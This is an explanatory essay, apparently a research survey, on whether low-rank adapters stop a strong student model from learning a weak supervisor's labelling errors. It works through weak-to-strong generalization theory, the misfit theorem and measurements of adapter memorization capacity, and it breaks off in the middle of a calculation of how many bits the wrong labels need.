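# Low-rank adapters as a limit on learning a weak supervisor's errors

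## What is a low-rank adapter, and why might it stop a student copying its supervisor's errors?

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a method for fine-tuning a large neural network that keeps the original weights fixed and trains only a small correction added to them. Most users choose it to save memory, but it may also help with supervising AI systems. When a capable model learns from labels supplied by a less capable model or a person, some of the labels are wrong, and the capable model can learn the mistakes along with the task. If the correction has limited capacity, or cannot move the model far from its starting point, the model might learn the task without the mistakes. How plausible that is depends on what LoRA restricts and on what kind of mistakes the labels contain.

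### Weak-to-strong training

People increasingly have to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) study a laboratory version of this problem, with a small model in place of the person. Their language tasks are all yes-or-no questions. For these tasks, they fine-tune a small pretrained model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels for half of a dataset and have it predict labels for the other half. Its predictions, right or wrong, are the weak labels. The researchers then fine-tune a much larger pretrained model, the strong student, on the weak labels. They fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels instead. That copy's score is the ceiling, roughly what the student could reach if its supervision had no errors.

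The usual summary of the result is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor answers 60 percent of test questions correctly, the ceiling is 90 percent and the student reaches 75. The student has closed 15 of the 30 points between supervisor and ceiling, so its PGR is 0.5. A student at 90 would score 1, and one below its supervisor would score less than zero. PGR becomes erratic when supervisor and ceiling are close together, because it is calculated by dividing by the gap between them. EleutherAI, an open research group that ran the experiment on publicly available models, left out four datasets on which supervisor, student and ceiling all scored above 0.999 out of 1.

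A student can achieve a PGR above zero even though it never sees a label better than the supervisor's. Burns and colleagues suggest that a strong pretrained model already represents most of what the task requires, so the weak labels only have to identify the task. In EleutherAI's Bayesian version of this explanation, the weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's heuristics than for the truth, but the pretrained student starts with a higher prior on the truth.

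Training pushes against that prior, because the training loss falls whenever the student matches a weak label, even a wrong one. If the supervisor gets 600 of 1,000 test questions right, a student that always gives the supervisor's answer also gets 600 right, so the numerator of the PGR is zero however capable the student is. The student can score higher only by disagreeing with the supervisor. On yes-or-no questions, it gains a point each time it contradicts one of the supervisor's 400 errors and loses one each time it contradicts a correct answer. The student with 750 right answers might agree with 570 of the supervisor's 600 correct answers and contradict 180 of its 400 errors.

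The test questions are new to the student, so perfect imitation here means predicting how the supervisor would have answered questions it never labelled for the student. EleutherAI distinguish this from ordinary overfitting to individual training examples. A student could memorise every training label and still be unable to predict the supervisor's answers to new questions.

### Errors with and without a pattern

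A person grading 1,000 answers as correct or incorrect might press the wrong key on 200 of them at random. These wrong labels are idiosyncratic errors. They follow no pattern in the answers' content, so a student can reproduce them only by memorizing the examples one at a time.

Another grader might never slip but call every fluent answer correct. If 200 of the 1,000 answers are fluent and false, this grader is also 80 percent accurate. These errors are systematic, meaning that a rule produces them, so a student can fit all 200 by learning the rule. Unlike a memorized slip, the rule also carries over to new questions, although memorizing slips can still reduce a student's accuracy in less direct ways.

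Most real supervisors make both sorts of error, and the boundary between them depends partly on the student, because a rule that the student cannot represent acts as noise in its training. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work this out for linear students under squared loss, where the mathematics is exact. Such a student inherits the part of a supervisor's error that lies within the set of functions it can represent, and in the simplest case it filters out the rest. They construct two situations in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's expected squared error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The only difference is that the large component of the error falls outside what the student can represent in the first situation and inside it in the second. Fine-tuning a language model is not linear, so the numbers do not transfer, but the warning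 about judging supervision by accuracy alone probably still applies.

To measure systematic copying, Burns and colleagues record how often the student and supervisor agree on test inputs, separating cases where the supervisor was right from cases where it was wrong. Agreement on the supervisor's errors can reveal copying because, if those errors were all random slips, the student could not predict them on held-out questions and would match one only where it happened to make a mistake itself. In the example above, the student agrees with 220 of the supervisor's 400 errors, or 55 percent.

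That figure needs a baseline, because some questions are hard even for a model trained on correct labels. That model will also get some of those 400 questions wrong, and on a yes-or-no question, any wrong answer will match the supervisor's. If it misses 80, we would expect 20 percent agreement without any copying. Most of the other 35 points would then look like imitation, though a student that had learned the task badly would also produce some of them. Agreement on the training set is a poorer guide, because it rises both when the student memorizes individual errors and when it learns general rules that reproduce them.

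### How the adapter works

A layer of a language model takes in a list of numbers, x, and multiplies it by a weight matrix W. Full fine-tuning may change every entry of W. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, the paper that introduced the method, freeze W and train two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is the correction:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W turns d_in inputs into d_out outputs, A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns, where r is the rank. For each input, A reduces the d_in numbers to r numbers, and B expands those into d_out numbers. The layer scales the result by α/r and adds it to the output of the frozen W. At rank 1, the correction depends on a single direction in the input and adds a multiple of a single direction to the output. At rank 8, it has eight such pairs of directions.

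Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the product BA is zero and the student's first predictions are exactly those of the pretrained model. The first update changes only B, because no change to A can affect the output while B is zero. The constant α sets the strength of the correction. Dividing α by r makes the best learning rate roughly the same at every rank, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, the AI company Thinking Machines' 2025 comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning over a wide range of settings.

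The adapter has r × d_in trainable numbers in A and r × d_out in B, or r(d_in + d_out) altogether. For a matrix of 4096 by 4096 at rank 8, sizes that *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) also uses as its example, the sum is

8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536

against 4096 × 4096 = 16,777,216 for the full matrix. LoRA trains one number for every 256 that full fine-tuning would. Doubling the rank doubles the count, and at rank 16 it is still below 1 percent of the matrix.

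Whoever trains the model also has to choose which matrices get an adapter. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, alternates attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, with feedforward (or MLP) layers, which process each position separately. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices. Current practice is to adapt the matrices in both kinds of layer, and Thinking Machines found that the feedforward layers matter most. On Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, attention-only adapters at rank 256 did worse than feedforward-only adapters at rank 128, although each had about 250 million trainable numbers.

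So an adapter's size depends on which matrices it covers as well as on its rank. On that same model, a rank-256 adapter has about 250 million trainable numbers if it covers only attention and about 700 million if it covers all the matrices. A rank-1 adapter over all the matrices has about 3 million, and one of rank 8, the setting EleutherAI used for its students, would have more than 20 million. That is a tiny fraction of the model, but far more than the number of labels in a training set of perhaps ten thousand yes-or-no answers. How the adapter's capacity compares with the information in those labels depends on how many bits each trainable number can hold.

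A low-rank update can still teach a model a lot. When Hu and colleagues adapted two types of attention matrix in GPT-3 for the task of turning questions into database queries, accuracy was 73.4 percent at rank 1 and 73.5 percent at rank 64. They did not expect a low rank to be enough for every task. For example, if the task were in a language the model had not seen in pretraining, they thought retraining the whole model could well do better.

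### What the restriction might do

People who expect LoRA to protect a student from bad labels usually have one of two mechanisms in mind, and often run them together.

The anchor claim is that the low-rank update keeps the student's predictions close to those its pretrained weights already favour. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) describes the general hypothesis that training fewer parameters should keep the fine-tuned model from diverging far from the base model. If the pretrained student tends to favour correct answers, staying close to its original predictions would make it less likely to copy the supervisor's errors.

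The original LoRA experiments offer some suggestive evidence. In one layer of GPT-3, Hu and colleagues compared a trained rank-4 update with the frozen weight matrix W. The update lined up with directions already present in W much better than random directions did. It amplified weak directions in W, by a factor of about 21, rather than the dominant ones. Hu and colleagues think the adapter amplifies features that the model learned in pretraining but was not emphasizing, which is close to what weak-to-strong training needs. Sebastian Raschka, who writes practical guides to machine learning, likewise recommends LoRA for tasks where the pretrained model already has most of the required ability. But a pretrained language model surely represents fluency as well as truth, so an adapter that amplifies existing features could amplify the wrong one.

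The capacity claim is that the update has no room to store the wrong labels. Steele (2026), in *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise*, proves that once the training set is large enough relative to the rank, there are labellings that no update of that rank can fit. Steele adds that for classification, where an answer only has to land on the correct side of a boundary, the bound is a qualitative guide and not a tight limit. However, Thinking Machines conclude that at the dataset sizes typical of post-training, the training that follows pretraining, LoRA has enough capacity to store the essential information.

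Either claim could hold without the other. A high-rank adapter may have ample room for every wrong label and still end a short training run close to the original model. Rank limits the number of directions in which the weights can move, but not how far they move. A rank-1 correction therefore has very little room for arbitrary labels, but its entries can still grow large enough to swamp the output of W on nearly every input.

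Measurements of forgetting, the loss of abilities the base model had before fine-tuning, also suggest that the claims should be considered separately. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning even when both fit the new task equally well, so LoRA's lower forgetting cannot be due only to learning the task less well. With large learning rates, however, some LoRA models forgot more than fully fine-tuned ones. LoRA's protection against forgetting, where it exists, seems to depend on how the model is trained as well as on the rank.

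The claims also imply different protection against the two graders. Lack of room could plausibly stop a student from storing 200 unrelated slips, but it seems unlikely to stop the student from learning that fluent answers count as correct, since that one rule covers all 200 errors and takes up little space. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes students trained on number sequences from a teacher model instructed to love cats. After full fine-tuning, a student named the cat as its favourite animal 3 percent of the time; with a rank-1 adapter, it did so 87 percent of the time. A fondness for cats is not a labelling error, and the teacher was no weaker than the student, but the result shows that a very small update can hold a patterned trait.

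The hypothesis therefore depends mainly on the anchor to keep the student from learning systematic errors, and the anchor helps only if the pretrained student favours the truth over the supervisor's rule. Burns and colleagues tried using LoRA to improve weak-to-strong training and saw no improvement at any rank. Their weak labels came from small language models, whose mistakes can include both slips and systematic errors, so we can't tell from the result which of the two claims failed.

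## Why would limiting what a student can fit help it beat its supervisor?

A student that cannot fit its weak labels exactly must disagree with its supervisor somewhere, but those disagreements could make it worse. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that, under certain conditions, the disagreements improve the student on balance. Their theorem is a precise argument for restricting the student, although LoRA does not meet its conditions.

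### The misfit theorem

The theorem concerns tasks where the answer is a number. Write D(f, g) for the squared difference between the predictions of two functions, averaged over all the inputs that might come up. Let f* be the truth, w the supervisor and s the trained student. The supervisor's error is then D(w, f*) and the student's is D(s, f*). The misfit, D(s, w), is how far the student remains from the weak labels. The theorem says that

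D(s, f*) ≤ D(w, f*) − D(s, w)

so the student beats its supervisor by at least the misfit.

The conditions all concern the student, and the supervisor's errors can be of any size and follow any pattern. The functions the student can express must form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in it. The set must contain the true function, and training must find the function in the set that is closest to the supervisor over all inputs, not just over a training sample. A student that trains only a final linear layer on top of frozen pretrained layers meets the convexity condition, because any weighted average of two linear functions is linear.

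The proof treats functions as points, with D as the squared distance between them. Suppose we move from s a fraction t of the way towards the truth. By convexity, the student can also express the function we arrive at. Its squared distance from the supervisor is

D(s + t(f* − s), w) = D(s, w) + 2tP + t²D(s, f*)

where P is the average over inputs of (f* − s)(s − w). Since s is already as close to w as the student can get, the left-hand side cannot be smaller than D(s, w). So 2P + tD(s, f*) is at least zero for every t between 0 and 1, and letting t shrink towards zero shows that P is at least zero too. Now set t = 1. The left-hand side becomes the supervisor's error, and the right-hand side is the misfit plus 2P plus the student's error. Dropping 2P gives the theorem.

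If the student can express every linear function of some fixed features, P is zero and the gain equals the misfit. In simulations by Charikar and colleagues with a two-layer supervisor and an eight-layer student, the gain nearly equaled the misfit across 100 regression tasks.

### An example in the plane

Let each function be a point in a plane, with the truth at (0, 0) and the weak labels at (0.3, 0.4). The supervisor's error is its squared distance from the truth, 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25. If the student can use only the horizontal axis, the closest it can get to the weak labels is (0.3, 0). Its misfit, the squared distance to the weak labels, is 0.4² = 0.16, and its error is 0.3² = 0.09, which is 0.25 minus 0.16. If the student can use the whole plane, it matches the weak labels exactly, so its misfit is 0 and its error is 0.25, the same as the supervisor's.

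The 0.3 survives in both cases because the student can express it. The restriction to the horizontal axis removes the 0.4 and does nothing else. Other restrictions on the same student give different results:

| What the student may use | Where it ends up | Misfit | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plane | (0.3, 0.4) | 0 | 0.25 |
| Horizontal axis | (0.3, 0) | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Vertical axis | (0, 0.4) | 0.09 | 0.16 |
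| Disc of radius 0.2 around the truth | (0.12, 0.16) | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Horizontal line at height −0.5 | (0.3, −0.5) | 0.81 | 0.34 |

A student on the vertical axis keeps the larger part of the error, so it gains less. If the weak labels had been at (0.5, 0), a student on the horizontal axis would have copied them exactly and gained nothing. The same is true of a student that can express all of its supervisor's systematic error.

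The disc limits how far the student can move, not its direction, so it resembles the anchor claim that LoRA keeps the student near its pretrained predictions. It shrinks both parts of the error, including the 0.3 that restricting the student to the horizontal axis does not reduce. Centring the disc on the truth makes the anchor look more effective than it would be, since a real student does not start there. The theorem still holds for any disc that contains the truth, but it is hard to apply to LoRA because limiting rank does not limit distance.

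The line at height −0.5 does not pass through the truth. The student restricted to that line has the largest misfit in the table and does worse than its supervisor. Charikar and colleagues produced the same effect by swapping the two models, so that the better one supplied the labels. The misfit then measured how much accuracy the student lost. A large misfit is therefore a good sign only if we have some reason to think the student can express the truth.

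### Does the theorem apply to LoRA?

Real students are trained on a limited number of labels and can rarely express the truth exactly. Charikar and colleagues show that if the student can get within ε of the truth and is trained on n weak labels, the inequality still holds up to added terms that shrink like √ε and 1/n^(1/4). These terms can be large. On ESOL, a dataset of molecular properties, the supervisor's error minus the misfit was negative for four of the eight supervisors, which is impossible for a squared error, while the students' true errors ranged from 1.39 to 3.44. Ranking students by this difference still identified the best one on two of three molecular datasets.

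The yes-or-no tasks common in weak-to-strong experiments normally use cross-entropy, a loss on predicted probabilities, instead of squared error. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem to this case, but only for an unusual training method. The student minimizes the divergence between its own probabilities and the supervisor's in the opposite direction from standard training. It also averages the probabilities of k classifiers, because a single classifier's possible outputs do not form a convex set. The guarantee then holds up to a term that shrinks like 1/√k, and it covers the loss but not accuracy.

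In their language experiments, Mulgund and Pabbaraju used the smallest GPT-2 model as supervisor and larger GPT-2 models as students, training only the classifiers on top. Larger students had lower test loss. They also disagreed more with the supervisor (a higher misfit), presumably because their pretrained features differed more from the supervisor's. The misfit was bigger than the actual gain, which Mulgund and Pabbaraju attribute largely to the students' inability to express the true task exactly.

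LoRA fails the convexity condition more directly. Two matrices of rank r can have an average of rank 2r. For example, if one matrix's only non-zero entry is in the top left corner and another's is in the bottom right, each has rank 1 but their average has rank 2. A student limited to rank r can therefore express two functions but not their average.

This can reverse the theorem's conclusion. Suppose the student in the plane example can use either axis but nothing between them, much as a rank-1 correction could use either of those two corner entries but not both. If the truth is at (1, 0) and the weak labels are at (0.4, 0.5), the supervisor's error is 0.6² + 0.5² = 0.61. The student could reach the truth, but the allowed point closest to the weak labels is (0, 0.5), with a misfit of 0.16. The student's error there is 1² + 0.5² = 1.25, about twice the supervisor's. If the theorem applied,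 the error would be at most 0.45. The student has kept the larger of the two patterns in its labels, which happened to be the supervisor's mistake. A low-rank fit to a matrix of labels can go wrong in the same way when the supervisor's rule is stronger than the truth.

Freezing A at its random starting value and training only B would make the set of possible corrections to a single matrix convex. The functions the network can express would still generally not form a convex set, because its predictions are not linear in its weights. Full fine-tuning has the same problem, which may not matter much in practice. Charikar and colleagues broke convexity in their simulations by passing a linear student's output through a nonlinear function, and the gain still tracked the misfit for all three functions they tried.

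The student also has to be able to learn the truth with a small update, which may not be possible if the task requires something new. If the adapter is too small, the student is in the same position as the student on the line at height −0.5.

### Which of the supervisor's errors get through

The plane example takes as given how much of the error the student can express. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) calculates it for a supervisor and student that are both linear regressions on frozen pretrained features. The paper assumes that both sets of features are good enough for the task, so the supervisor's error comes mainly from noise in the n labels it learned from. Statisticians call this kind of error variance, because a supervisor trained on a different noisy sample would make different mistakes.

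The noise is random, but the trained supervisor is a fixed function of its features, so it makes the same mistakes on the same kind of input. Those mistakes are systematic only for a student with the same features.

Dong and colleagues make this exact using three dimensions. The supervisor's intrinsic dimension, d_w, is the number of independent directions in which its features vary from one example to another, and d_s is the same for the student. The overlap between the two sets of directions is d_o, which lies between zero and the smaller of d_w and d_s. If the label noise has variance σ², the student trains on N weak labels and the features are Gaussian, then

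supervisor's variance = σ²d_w / (n − d_w − 1)

student's variance = σ²[d_o + (d_s/N)(d_w − d_o)] / (n − d_w − 1)

The student inherits all of the overlapping part of the supervisor's variance, and more weak labels don't reduce it. The rest of the variance is multiplied by d_s/N, so it shrinks as the number of weak labels, N, grows. Dong and colleagues give the example of identifying a car's make. Suppose the supervisor relies on body shape and the student on the logo. The supervisor's mistakes about body shapes are almost unrelated to logos, so they average out over many cars.

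In one of their simulations, d_w is 200, d_s is 100 and the overlap is 10. By the formula, the student's variance is 14.5 percent of the supervisor's with 1,000 weak labels and about 6 percent with 10,000. If the overlap is 90, the figures are 50.5 and 45.6 percent, so ten times as many labels reduce the variance only slightly. In the simulation with the larger overlap, the student still beat its supervisor, but it did worse than the same strong model trained directly on the n noisy labels used to train the supervisor.

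Dong and colleagues tested the theory by pairing one strong student with five supervisors to estimate people's ages from photographs, and the results agreed with it. PGR, the share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student closes, tended to be higher when the overlap was a smaller fraction of the supervisor's dimension. It also rose when they added noise to the training labels, as we would expect if students gain by averaging away noise. In the simulations, the student could fail to beat its supervisor when noise was not the main source of error.

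The intrinsic dimension d_s is the rank of the covariance matrix of the student's features over the data, not the rank of an adapter, so a lower adapter rank does not necessarily mean less inherited error. To extend their analysis to fine-tuning in general, Dong and colleagues treat the model as approximately linear and count the output's sensitivity to each trainable parameter as a feature. By that count, even a rank-1 adapter on one 4096 by 4096 matrix starts training with up to 4,096 features, one for each entry of B (the entries of A have no effect yet).

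Lowering the rank might reduce d_s, but d_s affects only the part of the error that more weak labels would also remove. To reduce the error inherited from the supervisor, the smaller adapter would have to lose features that the student shares with the supervisor while keeping the ones it needs for the task, and a low rank doesn't favor that outcome.

### Shrinking the student and forgetting hard skills

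*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) studies a restriction on the size of the student's weights instead of on dimension. The student is a linear model trained with a ridge penalty, which pulls all its weights towards zero. This can help if the supervisor's own penalty was too small for the noise in its data, because the student then corrects some of the supervisor's overfitting. If the supervisor's penalty was already at or above the best value, a student with the same kind of penalty can never beat it.

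However, a student can beat even a supervisor with the best possible penalty if the student's own penalty is lighter in a direction that pretraining has aligned with the truth. The closer the alignment, the better the student does. This supports a qualified version of the anchor claim, in which a uniform penalty on the student corrects one particular fault in the supervisor, while a penalty that is lighter in the right direction can help more generally.

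Moniri and Hassani also give a reason to limit training that is unrelated to wrong labels. In their example, holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language takes vocabulary and grammar, which are easy to learn but specific to that language, and logical reasoning, which is hard to learn but useful for many tasks. In their model, the supervisor learns the easy skill but misses the hard one, which the student already has from pretraining. They prove that after one training step on the weak labels, the student has learned the easy skill and kept the hard one.

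They warn that too much training on the weak labels can make the student forget the hard skill. The labels don't reflect that skill, so the student can fit them better by no longer using it. This is one argument for stopping training early. But the theorem covers only one training step, and it doesn't establish how many steps would be too many or whether the student would forget more slowly with a low-rank update.

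In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) study a two-layer student over many training steps and find that it can avoid forgetting. The student keeps its features for other tasks if nearly all the training inputs concern the target task, the other tasks occupy enough of the network, and the algorithm applies a particular nonlinear transformation to the supervisor's outputs. In a simulation, the neurons for a second task stayed almost perfectly aligned with their original feature. After standard fine-tuning on correct labels and a broad mix of inputs, they aligned with the target task's feature instead, at about 0.8.

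The two procedures differ in both inputs and labels, so the comparison does not show that weak labels themselves protect old skills. Awano and Suzuki also leave the output layer out of their analysis. They expect that training this layer would drive the other tasks' contributions to zero, because the weak labels contain no information about those tasks. They suggest penalizing the layer's movement away from its starting values. This penalty is an explicit form of the anchor and does not limit rank.

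### When fitting every weak label does no harm

*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) shows that a student with frozen features can fit nearly any labels from a weak supervisor almost exactly under certain conditions, including a small enough penalty on the student's weights. Such a student could never improve on its supervisor if fitting the labels always meant copying the supervisor.

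Wu and Sahai (2024), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, prove that a student can beat its supervisor even when it fits the supervisor's errors. Their student can represent the supervisor perfectly and fits every weak label it trains on, right or wrong. The supervisor is barely more accurate than a coin toss, but with enough weak labels, the student's accuracy on new yes-or-no questions approaches 100 percent.

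This is compatible with the misfit theorem, which measures misfit over all inputs. The student agrees with its supervisor on every training example. On new questions, however, the student is nearly always right and the supervisor is right about half the time, so they disagree on about half.

Both models in the proof are linear classifiers with many more features than training examples, and each uses the smallest weights that fit its labels exactly. A few of the student's feature directions have much larger variance than the rest, and the truth lies along one of them. Small weights go further in a high-variance direction, so the student picks up the faint true signal in the weak labels there. It fits the remaining errors using tiny weights spread over a huge number of other directions, and these have little effect on a new question. If λ is the ratio of the surviving signal to this contamination,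 the student's accuracy is

1/2 + arctan(λ)/π

which is 50 percent when λ is 0, 75 percent when it is 1 and about 97 percent when it is 10.

Wu and Sahai also work out how many weak labels the student needs. Suppose the supervisor learned from n correct labels. The student has n^p features, of which n^r are high-variance directions that together hold a share n^(−q) of the total variance. Write q_w and r_w for the supervisor's versions of q and r. As n grows, a student with n^u weak labels approaches perfect accuracy if

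u > q_w + r_w − min(1 − r, p + 1 − 2(q + r))

and random guessing if u is below that threshold. For instance, let p = 2.4, q = 1.1 and r = 0.3 for the student, and q_w = 1.6 and r_w = 0.2 for the supervisor. The threshold is 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2. With n = 1,000, that would be roughly 4,000 weak labels for a student with some 16 million features, although the theorem is about the limit of large n and such figures are only a rough guide. In simulations with n = 50, the student improved gradually as the number of weak labels grew, with no sudden jump.

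The proof also sets an upper limit on the number of weak labels. Wu and Sahai expect a student trained by gradient descent to start imitating its supervisor once the labels far outnumber the student's features. The student then has no spare directions to absorb the errors, and the function that best fits the labels is the supervisor itself. This is a problem for the capacity claim, that an adapter protects the student by lacking room for wrong labels. Shrinking a student until it can no longer memorize individual labels could push it towards imitation, if it can still express the supervisor's rule.

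They expect even a student with plenty of spare features to imitate its supervisor's error if that error lies along a direction that is fairly prominent for the student, though less prominent than the truth. With enough weak labels, the student would eventually learn that direction as well. Fluency could easily be such a direction for a language model whose supervisor marks every fluent answer as correct.

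## Is a low-rank adapter too small to memorize wrong labels?

A low-rank adapter is usually large enough to memorize wrong labels. On a large model, even a rank-1 adapter seems to have hundreds of times the capacity needed to store every random error in a typical set of weak labels. Adapters can run out of capacity, but the clearest examples involve much smaller adapters or much more data than weak-to-strong training normally uses. If a student avoids idiosyncratic errors in a short training run, the length of the run is a more likely reason than the size of the adapter.

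### Counting degrees of freedom

For a single weight matrix with d rows and k columns, a rank-r correction BA has r(d + k) trainable numbers, but r² of them are redundant. At rank 1, for example, doubling every entry of B and halving every entry of A leaves the product unchanged. The correction therefore has r(d + k − r) degrees of freedom. By Steele's theorem, when a dataset has more examples than this, there is at least one set of labels that no rank-r correction can fit.

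The proof compares the number of equations with the number of unknowns. Each example adds at least one equation, and when independent equations outnumber the unknowns, the equations have no solution for some choice of labels. Steele infers that once the wrong labels outnumber the degrees of freedom, the adapter cannot memorize them all and fits the dominant clean pattern instead.

Counting equations is a much weaker guide for class labels than for exact outputs, as Steele acknowledges. Suppose a student has one trainable number, b, and answers yes whenever its output, bx, is positive. On the examples x = 1 and x = 2, its outputs can match two target numbers exactly only if the second is twice the first. But it can produce two of the four possible pairs of answers, yes–yes and no–no. More generally, a linear classifier with p weights can fit half of the possible labellings of 2p examples,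 as long as the examples have no special alignment. A deep network may fit more.

The theorem also concerns the worst case, and the labelling that no adapter can fit may be one that no supervisor would produce. Weak labels are mostly right, and a student that already knows the task can fit the right ones using little of the adapter's capacity. Sohn, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization Capacity for Additive Fine-Tuning with Small ReLU Networks*, calculate how many neurons it takes to fit the rest with a different kind of adapter, a small separate network that adds its output to the frozen model's. To change exactly N outputs in a large dataset and leave the others alone, a two-layer network needs 3N or 3N + 1 neurons in the worst case. Changing the output at one input without disturbing its neighbours requires a spike with three bends, and each neuron supplies one bend. Changing 200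 labels can therefore take about 600 neurons, whether the dataset has 1,000 examples or a million. With a third layer, the number of neurons grows only in proportion to √N. These results do not cover LoRA, but they suggest comparing an adapter's capacity with the number of wrong labels rather than the size of the dataset.

Finally, the theorem covers one matrix, but practitioners now usually adapt all of them. Llama-3.1-8B has 224 matrices in its attention and feedforward layers, and rank-1 corrections to all of them have about 2.6 million degrees of freedom. Even if we extend Steele's count to the whole model, it doesn't rule out memorizing any set of 20,000 labels.

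Steele did find a case where low-rank adapters didn't fully memorize wrong labels. Steele trained adapters on DistilBERT, a small language model, for 50 passes over AG News, a collection of news articles on four topics, with up to 60 percent of the labels randomly made wrong. With correct labels, adapters of every rank from 2 to 64 reached more than 99 percent accuracy on the training set. With many wrong labels, ranks 2 and 4 stopped short of full memorization, while ranks 32 and 64 came close to it even when 40 percent of the labels were wrong. A method for finding wrong labels uses this difference. The results appear only in a plot, without exact numbers, and they don't show by themselves whether the low-rank adapters lacked the capacity to memorize the labels or just learned more slowly.

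### Does noise call for a lower rank?

Steele also derives a best rank for noisy data. If η is the share of wrong labels, the expected error is roughly

C₁r^(−2α) + C₂(1 + η)rd/n

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. The first term is the error from having too low a rank to express the truth. The exponent α measures how fast that error shrinks as the rank rises (it has nothing to do with the α that scales a LoRA correction). The second term is the error from fitting accidents of the training sample, including its wrong labels. Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives a best rank proportional to

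[n / (d(1 + η))]^(1/(2α + 1))

So the best rank falls as noise rises, but only slightly. With α = 1, the exponent is 1/3. Going from no wrong labels to 40 percent then multiplies the best rank by (1/1.4)^(1/3) = 0.89, a reduction of about 11 percent. A best rank of 8 would become 7. With α = 2, the other end of the range that Steele considers typical, the reduction is about 6 percent. The amount of data matters much more. With α = 1, eight times as many examples would double the best rank.

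The effect of noise is weak because the formula assumes that wrong labels have the same constant, C₂, as ordinary sampling error, so 40 percent noise adds only 40 percent to the second term. If wrong labels were the only source of error in that term, going from 10 to 40 percent noise would lower the best rank by 37 percent. Steele tested six ranks from 2 to 64, each double the one before, on AG News with 30 percent noise, and found that a rank of about 8 did best. That comparison could not have detected a shift from 8 to 7, and results at a single noise level can't show how the best rank changes with noise.

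Another theoretical result limits the gap between a student's error on its training labels and its error on new labels from the same source. *Sharp Generalization Bounds for Foundation Models with Asymmetric Randomized Low-Rank Adapters* (Kratsios, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies adapters in which one of the two thin matrices stays frozen at random values. For an adapter of rank r trained on N examples, the gap is at most of order √(r/N), ignoring logarithms. But the constants are large, and when trainable parameters outnumber examples, as they usually do in weak-to-strong training, the bound exceeds the largest possible gap. Even a tighter bound would not guarantee that the student learns the truth. The labels come from the supervisor, so a small gap means that the student matches the supervisor about as well on new questions as on the training questions.

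### Measuring capacity in bits

A more direct way to measure how much an adapter can store is to fill it with random data. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method for whole models and estimated that GPT-family models hold about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) applies it to LoRA.

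They build sequences of 64 tokens, the word-like units that a language model reads and predicts. They draw each token at random from a list of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and each sequence carries 704. Nothing in one sequence helps to predict another. After training the adapter on a set of sequences, they calculate how many bits the model would need to encode each one, which is −log₂ of the probability it assigns to the sequence. If a sequence takes 300 bits, the adapter must have stored the other 404. If it takes more than 704, they count zero. They repeat this with larger and larger sets until the total number of stored bits stops rising, and they take the highest total as the adapter's capacity. As a check, they also score sequences the model never trained on, and measure less than a quarter of a bit stored for each.

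Most of the long runs used a small model with 2.2 million parameters:

| What was trained | Trainable numbers | Bits per number after 16,000 steps | Bits per number after 256,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 2.2 million | 3.04 | 3.95 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 16 | 197,000 | 2.91 | 3.40 |
| LoRA on feedforward layers, rank 5 | 38,000 | 2.61 | 3.06 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 3 | 37,000 | 2.42 | 2.99 |
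| LoRA on all matrices, rank 1 | 12,000 | 1.70 | 2.39 |
| LoRA on attention layers, rank 8 | 37,000 | 1.35 | 2.03 |

An adapter therefore stores between about 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. Low rank reduces capacity mainly because there are fewer parameters to train, though each one also stores somewhat less. Between ranks 1 and 16, total capacity grew slightly faster than the rank.

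How much an adapter can memorize also depends on where it is placed. At almost the same size, the feedforward adapter held about 1.5 times as much as the attention adapter. The difference was larger on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained model with half a billion parameters, where the feedforward adapter stored 2.27 bits per number and the attention adapter 0.53. Tan and colleagues caution that the attention adapters were sensitive to the learning rate, so better settings might narrow the gap.

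Rank-1 adapters on all the matrices of a pretrained model reached 2.22 bits per number on Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.00 on Qwen2.5-1.5B after 16,000 steps. Both figures were still rising, and continuing the Qwen2.5-0.5B run to 64,000 steps raised its figure to 2.53. Three older models from the Pythia family gave lower figures, between 0.73 and 1.32.

A pretrained model's knowledge did little to crowd out arbitrary data or to help an adapter store it. At first, an adapter stored only 0.71 bits per number on a randomly initialized model, against 2.80 on the pretrained one, but the random model's outputs were too small to express confidence in any token. Once Tan and colleagues added a single trainable number to scale those outputs, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per number on the random model and 2.96 on the pretrained one. This is some evidence against the idea that pretraining leaves an adapter no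 room for data that does not fit what the model knows.

### How many bits do the wrong labels need?

Suppose a supervisor labels 20,000 yes-or-no questions and gets a random 20 percent of them wrong. To reproduce all the labels, a student that knows the right answers needs to store only which 4,000 are wrong. That takes

−0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.8 log₂ 0.8 = 0.72

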